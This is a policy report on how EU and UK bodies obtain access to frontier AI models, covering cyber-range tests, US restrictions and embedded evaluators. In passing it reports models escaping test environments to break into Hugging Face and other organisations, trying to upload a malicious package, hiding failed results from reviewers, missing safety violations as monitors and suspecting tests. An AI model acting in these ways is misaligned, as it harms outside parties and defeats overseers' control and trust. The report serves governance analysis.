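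On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, about three months after Anthropic's offer. Newman (2026) reports in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* that ENISA had already received OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra. *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (Nieuws.nl, 2026) attributes the wait partly to negotiations over how far ENISA could use Mythos 5. The Commission credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, which suggests that access came through agreement more than legal demand. ENISA was also a version behind from the start, because Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 for verified organisations on 1 September without including the agency.

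### Models that nobody in Europe can buy

In April, Laura Caroli, a researcher who had helped draft the AI Act, told Politico that the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic had not put Mythos on the market. If it had, the company would have faced binding duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, however, a company's internal use of a model also counts as putting it on the market if that use is essential to a product or service in the EU, or if it affects the rights of people there.

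It is unclear which unreleased models meet that test. A model that a company uses to run a service for European customers probably does. If the company only experiments with the model, it has a good argument that the model does not, especially because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale.

Two incidents that summer made the question urgent. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Separately, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), drawing on reporting by Euronews, says that both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. These requests may have been part of the August batch. Virkkunen said on 9 October that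 the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world and asked, among other things, whether the models ran in environments they could not break out of.

Some lawyers say that the research exemption prevents the Commission from regulating such tests. Their reading fits the exemption's purpose, which is to let companies experiment before they have anything to sell. But an exemption for testing makes most sense when the effects stay inside the laboratory, and these tests harmed outsiders. If an escaped model broke into a platform that held Europeans' data, the Commission could argue that the test had affected their rights. It would still have to persuade a court that an accident was a "use" of the model.

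The Commission has a stronger case if the company already sells the same model in Europe. The provider would then undoubtedly have to assess and reduce the model's risks, and the dispute would be over whether that duty covers the provider's own tests. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that regulators pay too much attention to the terms of a model's release and too little to how people deploy it. They blame the Hugging Face attack on the company's decision to relax the safeguards and on inadequate isolation. A regulator that waited for a product launch would not have examined either factor.

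As of early December 2026, the Commission's only public enforcement against model developers appears to have been requests for information, and the argument over the exemption was unresolved.

### Lack of access, staff and jurisdiction

The EU faced several obstacles at once, and they changed over the year:

| Period in 2026 | EU access to Mythos | Commission's power to compel a developer | American restrictions |
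|---|---|---|---|
| April and May | Talks, but no testing | Not yet in force | Washington opposed wider access |
| Mid-June | Offer to ENISA, not yet carried out | Not yet in force | Licence required for any foreign person |
| August | None reported | In force, but disputed for unreleased models | Lifted, though the government could reimpose them |
| From 10 September | ENISA testing Mythos 5, but not 5.1 | Same as in August | Same as in August |

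The AI Office had no access in April because Anthropic had chosen the British institute as a tester but not the EU's agencies. Distance does not explain that choice, since London is about as far from San Francisco as Brussels is. In June the obstacle was an American order that would have applied to any foreign agency. The published accounts do not show how much of the three-month delay after that was due to the US government, the terms Anthropic wanted, or the EU's own security arrangements.

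If Law is right about why Anthropic preferred the British, the AI Office lacked access partly because it had too few known experts. This would be hard to fix, because an office without models to test has trouble building a record as a tester. ENISA's tests may help, but ENISA advises on cybersecurity and does not enforce the AI Act, so its findings still have to reach people in Brussels who can act on them.

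The Commission's August powers came too late for Mythos Preview. Even if they had been in force in June, they would not have been enough to obtain Mythos 5, because Anthropic would have needed an American licence to obey a European order to hand it over. The Commission could have threatened a fine, but only the US government could have granted the licence. A host regulator cannot remove this disadvantage by hiring better staff or passing a stronger law.

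EU officials still foresaw a good deal from public evidence. The British institute published its assessment of Mythos Preview in April, finding a significant advance on earlier models but leaving open whether Mythos could break into well-defended systems. The AI Office had not tested Mythos, but its director, Lucilla Sioli, told the hearing on 6 May that the model's skill at hacking was linked to improvements in its other abilities, and that other models would soon catch up. Her prediction was borne out five days later, when OpenAI's offer of a comparable model became public.

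Some of the necessary work did not require a frontier model or help from Anthropic. Despina Spanou, a senior Commission official, told the same hearing that Europe should not forget basic security. In LaCasse's account, 21 of the 27 member states had passed national laws implementing NIS2, the EU directive on network security. The other six could have reduced their exposure to AI-assisted attacks by doing the same.

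Published reports were less useful for checking how a company controlled its models. In September, Anthropic disclosed that in one badly configured test Mythos 5 had reached the open internet and tried to upload a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A regulator could learn from this to ask how tests are isolated, but it had to rely on the company's account of how often such incidents happened and whether the fix had worked. The AI Office needs internal records to write or enforce a rule about containment, and it asked for more of them in its formal requests.

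### How often companies delayed releases in Europe

The restrictions on Mythos were unusual. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study published by the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examined 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in Britain, relative to their release in the United States. Meta had the highest share, at about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in Britain.

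Few of these delays involved the best model of the day. Using Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, the study found that Britain never waited for the leading model and that the EU waited only once, for 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Developers in the EU, and any regulator that wanted to test the model, could use it through its programming interface from the first day.

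The study tentatively attributes 56 of 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation. Data protection law was the usual problem, especially over training on personal data, and models that handled images, audio or video seem to have faced more trouble than those that handled only text. In nine cases the main cause was something else, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. The reasons come from public sources, and a company may blame a regulator for a product that was not ready.

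Britain and the EU had broadly similar data protection laws, so the difference between them probably came from how regulators applied those laws. GovAI's study points to tougher enforcement in the EU and slower guidance on what the law meant for language models. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, but its data end before the Commission could enforce the Act against model providers.

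In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in either market, but Anthropic and OpenAI released several specialised models only to selected organisations. After the June directive, the study suggested that American national security concerns might now limit European access more than European regulation does. Ordinary commercial delays had rarely stopped European agencies from testing leading models, but the newer restrictions apply to the models whose dangers regulators most need to assess.

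## The UK AI Security Institute: testing foreign models by agreement

The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, while most European agencies were still asking about it. The institute has no legal right to see any model. Developers give it access voluntarily, usually before release, and in September 2026 a request from the White House was apparently enough to interrupt the arrangement.

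### How the institute obtains models

The institute grew out of a warning from companies whose models it now tests. In 2023, then prime minister Rishi Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in Downing Street. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak recalls them warning that AI was improving ever faster, that this would greatly affect jobs, national security and the work of government, and that the pace surprised even them. He announced the institute that November at the Bletchley Park summit.

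The AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and it does not regulate anyone. It says it has more than 100 technical staff, some recruited from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with substantial funding and computing power. Bloomberg calls it the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). By comparison, the EU unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July. The institute also has close links to ministers. In May, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also advising the prime minister on AI.

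No statute sets the terms of a test, so each developer decides which model to hand over, when, and with which protections removed. For example, OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, between 10 and 13 November, and turned off the model's safeguards against hacking, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI published its safety report on the model on 17 November, and the institute published its results, with a technical report, on 1 December.

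The safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse to help with hacking, so a tester with an ordinary account would mostly learn how well it refuses. To find out what the model could do if somebody stole it or tricked it into cooperating, the tester needs a version with the safeguards switched off. Only the developer of a closed model can supply that version.

The companies probably benefit from an expert outside opinion, since the institute works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and from being able to tell other governments that a public body has examined the model. The institute has published results that make a model look dangerous, but those results have mostly supported what the developer had already said. A finding that contradicted the developer would be a better test of how freely the institute can publish.

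If the institute finds something alarming before a model's release, it can tell the developer and ministers, but it cannot order a delay. The EU's AI Office can restrict a model's sale, and a medicines regulator can withhold approval.

Britain is only a partial example of a country far from AI developers, because Google DeepMind is based in London. The company has agreed to do research with the institute, and its presence must make it easier to find people nearby who understand large models. But Google DeepMind belongs to an American company, and the institute's prominent cyber results in 2026 came from testing models made by Anthropic and OpenAI in San Francisco. Having a developer nearby does not explain how the institute got access to those models.

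### Three simulated networks

The institute measures a model's hacking ability partly with *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that the model has to attack on its own. The model must plan the attack, carry out many steps in the right order, and recover when one fails.

The first range that a model completed was The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute had deliberately left a route through the network. In April, Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Gentic.news reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well soon afterwards. GPT-5.5 also scored 71.4% on a set of expert-level puzzles that each require exploiting a security flaw, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for the earlier GPT-5.4.

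By May the institute had a newer version of Mythos Preview. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that this version was also the first model to solve Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system.

| Results published in 2026 | Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| April or May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later given as 3 of 10 |
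| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| 1 December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| 1 December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| 1 December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

If both versions of Mythos Preview had a true success rate of 45%, a gap as wide as 3 successes against 6 would still appear in about a quarter of comparisons with ten attempts each. The spring results show that models had begun to complete these attacks, but they are weak evidence of which model was better. The December results are much clearer, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would have only about a one in twenty chance of succeeding in all twelve runs.

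Zero Energy was also a harder target. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, followed many standard defensive practices, and had the NCSC review the design. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that nobody planted a way in, so the models had to find their own. They did this by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building or repairing tools, which the institute had not seen models do in its ranges before. In April the institute had left open whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra could break into at least this one.

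The attacks were cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. If the median is a fair guide, all twelve runs cost roughly $2,000 in model usage. The range itself took five months to design, build and secure, so most of the expense of this kind of testing is skilled people's time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that some news coverage compared the model's five hours with those five months, even though building the test and passing it are different tasks.

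The institute acknowledged the test's limits. Zero Energy had automated defences but no security team watching for intruders, so the result does not show whether a model could stay hidden on a live network. The range is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, which leaves less to search but also fewer ways in. A setup mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended, so although they had no passwords, they effectively started as attackers who already had a foothold. The next version will test breaking in and moving around inside as separate tasks.

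Other limits could make the models look weaker than they are. The models had no internet access, and the institute regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling". It also accepts that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting. A four-day test of a new model has time for attacks that take fifteen hours, but it would miss any that take weeks to develop. Testing dangerous models also carries risks, and one of the institute's evaluations led to an incident in July.

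Even with all this access, the institute misjudged how soon a model would pass its test. It had foreseen the kind of harm well enough to spend five months building the test, and it had repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards during the year, but its director, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". GPT-6 Astra had also been on sale for about three months when the institute published its result. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) dates the release to 3 September.

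### What the tests told ministers

Anthropic itself announced Mythos Preview's hacking ability, and within days the institute gave ministers an independent measurement of it. On 15 April two ministers told business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), that new AI models were becoming capable of work that had previously required rare expertise. techUK's summary of the letter, *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026), cites the institute's finding that models such as Mythos were substantially more capable of attacks than any it had tested before. Leicht reports that many European policymakers hear company warnings as a sales pitch. If so, confirmation from a government laboratory is useful even when it adds no new fact.

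Ministers are more likely to have learned something from the GPT-5.5 result that they could not have read in a company's report. The institute gave GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview the same tests and got similar scores. Mythos Preview was therefore not unique in its hacking ability, and keeping it off the market could delay the danger only briefly. Anthropic could not easily have found this out alone, because a company cannot normally test a competitor's model with the safeguards off.

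OpenAI warned the public before the institute did. In August, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its safety policy. A model reaches that level if, without human help, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical on 17 November. The institute's result, two weeks later, supported the rating, mainly on the second criterion. The institute may have told ministers sooner, since it had finished testing the model on 13 November.

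The confirmation was still useful because another outside evaluator, the private security-testing company Irregular, had been less alarmed. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but reported no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". The two findings may not conflict, since Irregular may have used tougher targets and the models in Zero Energy started with that accidental foothold. But a government with only Irregular's assessment would have had less reason to worry about well-run networks.

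The institute gave its most sweeping warning in a letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, dated 29 November (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read parts of it to a committee of MPs the next day (transcript: Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The two directors thought that AI might improve faster than people's ability to supervise it if development continued as it was, though they stressed how unsure they were. They also wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development.

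Some of the evidence for that came from the companies, and *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) gives two of their figures. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI valued the use of its research agents in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding share-based pay. Neither figure was independently audited, and the British government could have read both without a testing institute.

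The letter also drew on the institute's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra's behaviour. In Faisal's account, the model hid failed results from reviewers. When checking transcripts for known safety violations, it missed them in 19% of cases, and in 51% when it could also see the written reasoning. It suspected it was being tested in 85% of runs, which casts some doubt on the other figures because a model that suspects a test may behave better. These results bear directly on whether one AI system can supervise another, a question on which a government should be reluctant to rely on the developer's word.

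Burnham published the letter and proposed four principles for an international agreement: human control at every level, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and using AI for good. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) called on other nations to agree that humans must always keep control. Burnham also created and chairs a cabinet committee on AI. He told MPs that leading companies, including Anthropic, had also said that intervention was needed, so the institute was not his only source.

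On 1 December the NCSC told British organisations to reassess their risk. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) says the advice to IT teams was, in short, to connect fewer systems to the internet and install security updates within hours. Britain had local evidence that this was urgent. Burnham told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined. He also said there was evidence that AI had assisted a recent attack on the work and pensions ministry, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). An American agency might have run the same test on GPT-6.2 Astra, but it would not have received the reports that organisations sent to the NCSC.

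Each of these responses was either a request to British organisations or an invitation to other governments to talk. None required OpenAI or Anthropic to change a model.

### The American request to test first

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only, without first submitting it to the institute. This was the first time the company had left the institute out of testing before a release, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). Similar American organisations did have access. In June, a British minister had assured the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations to test both Mythos and Fable before they came out (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

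On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until American agencies had tested them. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

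A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official added that the companies were American and that the government had treated every new frontier model this way. If this was already the policy, the institute had still been able to test Mythos and Fable before their release. Either the Americans had gone first and left the British enough time, or the companies had not followed the policy.

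The security argument has some force, since a government that learns of a new hacking tool would want to fix its own networks before more people get it. But the institute tests models and does not attack anyone, and the request delayed work that could also have helped American defenders. The delay put Britain behind even if the Americans finished quickly, and a few weeks could matter a good deal to a hospital trying to repair its software before attackers get a similar model.

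Testing suffered more for some models than for others. When a company sells a model to the public, the institute can use it like any other customer, though with the safeguards on. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1 to partners and, in its launch announcement, limited access to American organisations, so British testers had no public version to use instead. The company said it was coordinating with the American government to widen access as quickly as possible.

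Britain's public response was mild. De Zoete acknowledged that the institute did not have Anthropic's model, and a British official told Bloomberg that Politico's account of the American request was correct. In the Commons, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about the missing model. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that Burnham acknowledged AI's "risks to national security". Ministers may have pressed harder in private, but they had no legal power they could threaten to use against either company.

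On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request and American companies could again give the institute models before release. Reuters repeated the report in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (Straits Times, 2026), but the companies and Trump's representatives did not immediately reply to its requests for comment. The November test is good evidence that the report was right about OpenAI, because the institute had GPT-6.2 Astra several days before its launch. It is less clear whether Anthropic has returned to its earlier practice.

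The White House gave no public reason for changing its mind. Two days before the Telegraph's story, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents, so the administration may have been taking AI risks more seriously in general. If so, Britain regained access because American politics changed, and it could lose that access if they change again.

### Would a legal right to test help?

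Some people in Britain already wanted binding rules rather than voluntary agreements. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In August 2026, Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* argued that it was time to keep that promise. Ritchie wrote that the original case had relied on what AI might one day do, but that the Chancellor had since told banks to brace for a major security event after Mythos uncovered thousands of unknown flaws. On 4 September, in a letter published by UK Parliament, the chair of the Commons science committee asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether it was considering new laws. The chair was responding to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, not to the missing Mythos 5.1.

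How much a British law would help depends on whether the American obstacle is a legal requirement or a request. A British statute could not have overcome the American licence requirement of June, just as the EU's could not. In September, however, the White House only made a request, as far as the reports show. A company that had to submit its models for testing before selling them in Britain would have had a reason to refuse that request, or at least to ask Washington for an exception.

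A legal duty would also have gaps. Anthropic did not offer Mythos 5.1 to British customers, so a law that applied only to models on sale in Britain would have missed it, much as the EU's rules missed Mythos Preview. A company that cooperates only because it must may also hand over no more than the law specifies. The institute has had access to unreleased models with their safeguards removed. To match the voluntary arrangement when it works, a statute would have to explicitly require both access before release and the removal of safeguards.

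## Placing staff inside companies and other regulators

The British institute had access to GPT-6.2 Astra for four days before its launch, which was enough to see what the model could do to a network. The testers could not learn from this how closely OpenAI monitors its models inside the company, or how soon a stronger one will arrive. People working inside the company can find out more, and in autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit some *embedded assessors*, outside evaluators whose staff work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. The assessors the two companies have named are private organisations, mostly American, and none answers to a foreign government.

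### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to give outside evaluators continuing access to the company. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started with a team of six from METR, which had already reviewed several of its risk reports. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six have company equipment and a place to work. Akinai (2026), writing for a Japanese news site, reports that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, points out that Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto what they publish.

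Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company did not simply publish more. Some of the relevant information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The evaluators are supposed to read this material and tell the public their conclusions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but it gives METR more access and broader rights to publish than its other evaluators.

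OpenAI followed in mid-November with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask an assessor to delay publication. A delay would be a particular problem for foreign regulators, who have to wait for the published report.

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn work there but did accept free use of the company's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In September, SE Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) argued that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too small and too close to the company, and because Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. Social ties can also cause bias, and METR discloses that some of its staff have strong ties to employees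 of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably force METR to step aside.

The hardest objection to answer is that a company can withdraw an evaluator's access. METR has criticised Anthropic in public, so a friendly relationship has not kept it quiet, but an evaluator that can lose its place inside a company has a reason to be selective about which disputes it raises.

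### What the evaluators learned

METR's first major finding that autumn did not depend on embedded access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the company's internal version of its August report. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models acting against their developers' intentions was low in July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

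Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version, and these led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A foreign official with only the public version would have had too much confidence in the monitoring.

That official could have corrected the mistake with the unpublished report alone, without being placed at Anthropic. Demanding that report would be much simpler for the European Commission than negotiating a permanent place for its staff.

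The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff were embedded at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that, at least on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

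In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate of just under two and said the speedup might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early warning threshold. A regulator whose rule depended on such a threshold would want to know how close the company was to it.

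Inside access did not remove the uncertainty. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up on its main benchmark fell from 1.9 times to 1.4. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has also cautioned that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reports.

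The October reviewers had much less access than METR had in November, and their weaker contract let Anthropic veto their whole review, but it redacted nothing. Redactions removed most of METR's best evidence. However, METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A regulator with the power to demand documents could use that table to decide what to request.

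Information gathered inside a company also goes out of date quickly. Both reviews of the August risk report covered the models of mid-July and appeared between three and four months later. In the meantime, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. Knowledge of how the company monitors its models, and where that monitoring is weak, should stay useful longer than a judgment about any one model, though a company can change its monitoring too.

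### What a European team could obtain

METR already works for the EU's AI Office and lists a partnership with the British institute. This gives those bodies access to METR's methods, but not to Anthropic's secrets. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, according to METR (2026), only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. The METR employee advising Brussels may therefore not know what a colleague has seen in San Francisco. Companies would be unlikely to give METR access without such rules, but the rules also stop a foreign government from learning companies' secrets through METR.

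Hungary instead proposed sending in officials' own experts, in an informal discussion paper published in October. It suggested a Frontier AI Safety Team of specialists from the EU. Bede (2026), in *Tanács Zoltán*, reports that the team would work inside a company while it was still developing and testing a model, assess the model's risks and, if necessary, slow or stop the work. Zoltán Tanács, the science and technology minister, defended the idea on 1 December as he arrived for a meeting of EU ministers in Brussels. He said that Amodei had just made similar proposals about outside experts, but that voluntary promises from companies were not enough.

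Compulsory measures have some political support. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). But testing can be done in a government laboratory in Europe, while the Hungarian team would have to work in California.

The AI Act gives the Commission no general right to station officials in a developer's offices. It also cannot order a company to stop training a model in the United States, especially one the company never offers in Europe. The American government could also keep the team out. Its June directive on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 would have applied to European officials at Anthropic as well as to the company's own foreign employees.

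A smaller version looks more achievable. European experts could visit a company for a few weeks by agreement, with the right to read its internal risk report and brief the AI Office under secrecy rules. They would have no power to stop development, so the company would probably be more willing to admit them. If they found something alarming, the Commission could still use its ordinary powers over sales in Europe.

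Visiting staff also need to know what to look for. Martino Lena argues that extra experts do not help much if they grade a company against standards it set itself. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model anyway and treated its underlying alignment as the main safeguard. More testing could not settle whether that was acceptable. Lena wants the AI Office to keep a public list of the stages at which developers make such judgments, so that they have to say what they decided and why. Visiting staff could then focus on the most important decisions, even during a short visit.

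### Examiners who work inside banks

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. The resident examiners in the largest American banks have a legal right to see the banks' records, and their agencies can order the banks to change, whereas METR can only publish its findings. Resident examiners also normally work in their own country, so they are a better precedent for an American regulator at Anthropic than for a European one.

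Examiners can become too deferential even when they have legal authority. After the financial crisis, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. Beim's 2009 report described staff who deferred too much to the banks and hesitated to challenge the consensus among their colleagues. One employee reported seeing "the capture set in" within three weeks of starting the job.

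This is easy to understand, because examiners need the bank's staff to explain its trades and models week after week, and staff give shorter answers to an examiner who antagonizes them. An evaluator at an AI company depends on its staff in the same way, and also has to worry that the company can end the arrangement.

Resident examiners can also miss things because they work in a different part of the company. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades run from its London office. The New York Times counted about 110 federal staff working inside the bank at the time, but none with the unit responsible. The Federal Reserve's inspector general later found that the New York Fed had identified the unit as a risk but never carried out a recommended examination, partly because it lost knowledge when staff moved on. Anthropic is much smaller than JPMorgan, but six evaluators will still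 have to choose which teams to watch.

American supervisors try to limit capture by moving senior examiners to another bank after some years. The law also bars senior examiners from working for a bank for a year after supervising it. The JPMorgan case shows a drawback of moving examiners, since the person who leaves may be the only one who remembers the warning.

The evidence that examiners go easy on future employers is weaker than the reputation of the "revolving door" suggests. The economists David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi traced the careers of American banking regulators through their published CVs. More regulators left when enforcement was intense than when it was quiet, which suggests that banks were hiring people who understood the rules rather than rewarding leniency. Better-educated regulators also tended to leave sooner.

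Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found the opposite pattern among American patent examiners, who granted more patents to firms that later hired them. AI evaluators may be closer to the patent examiners in one way, because there are few leading developers and an evaluator knows who the likely employers are. Banning evaluators from moving straight to a company they have evaluated would be a sensible precaution, although it would be hard on a small organisation that recruits from the same pool of people as the companies.

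### Postings to a better-informed regulator

A regulator can also send staff to a regulator abroad, which is usually easier to arrange than a posting to a foreign company. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long hosted staff from foreign regulators for months at a time, and in 2009 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency began exchanging liaison officials.

Officials posted to another regulator mostly learn how its staff work, including which questions they ask, which answers they distrust, and what they do when a company fails to reply. This knowledge goes out of date slowly because it is not tied to one product. The visiting officials may learn much less about the developer, since the host agency may not be free to show them a company's files. For example, the FDA could not share full inspection reports containing trade secrets with its European counterparts until the two sides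 signed a specific confidentiality agreement in 2017.

The British institute is an obvious place for other countries to send people who will test AI models. A visitor could learn how it built the Zero Energy range and what went wrong in the setup. That would save another government some of the five months the range took to build, and the lessons would still be useful after the next model came out. But the institute gets results on unreleased models by agreement with the developers, who would probably not welcome foreign visitors to those tests without being asked first.

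A posting mainly creates conflicts of loyalty between governments. The visitor may learn something that the home country urgently needs to know but the host country wants to keep quiet for a few weeks, as the White House wanted to do with new models in September. The two governments should agree beforehand what the visitor may report and to whom. The home country also needs someone who will act on the reports. For example, American regulators gave Japanese officials excellent information about the loss of reactor power, but the officials' agency did not pass it to the power companies.

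### Hiring from AI companies

A host government can hire a developer's former employees without asking the developer to open its offices. The British institute has relied heavily on such hires. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, who became its research director in 2024, had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Emirati nuclear regulator had done much the same when it hired experienced foreigners as staff.

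Recruits bring judgment that is hard to write down, such as a sense of when a model is deliberately underperforming on a test or when a result is suspiciously clean. They generally cannot bring their former employer's documents, and confidentiality agreements restrict what they may repeat. Their knowledge of specific models and plans would be out of date within months anyway. Their judgment should last for years, but it does not guarantee good forecasts. The institute found this when models completed its hardest range much sooner than it expected.

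Pay is the usual obstacle to hiring. Grimm's *Getting frontier access* recommends that Germany copy the British institute's higher pay and its freedom to employ foreigners. The EU has found hiring harder. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 people in the compliance and safety units alone.

Former employees who join a regulator may still own shares in the company whose models they will test, and those shares could be worth far more than their new salary. The regulator can require them to sell the shares, or it can keep them from working on that company's models. British civil servants must declare such interests, and the rules on outside appointments can delay or restrict the jobs they take when they leave.

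A recruit's shares in a former employer are easier to deal with than the habits of thought they learned there. Someone who spent five years at OpenAI may agree with it about which risks are serious and which tests are convincing, without any wish to help the company. An institute that hires from several developers, and also from hospitals, banks and the security services, is less likely to inherit one company's blind spots. Recruits from outside the developers will know less about training models but more about what a model could damage.

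## The network of safety institutes and the testing of open-weight models

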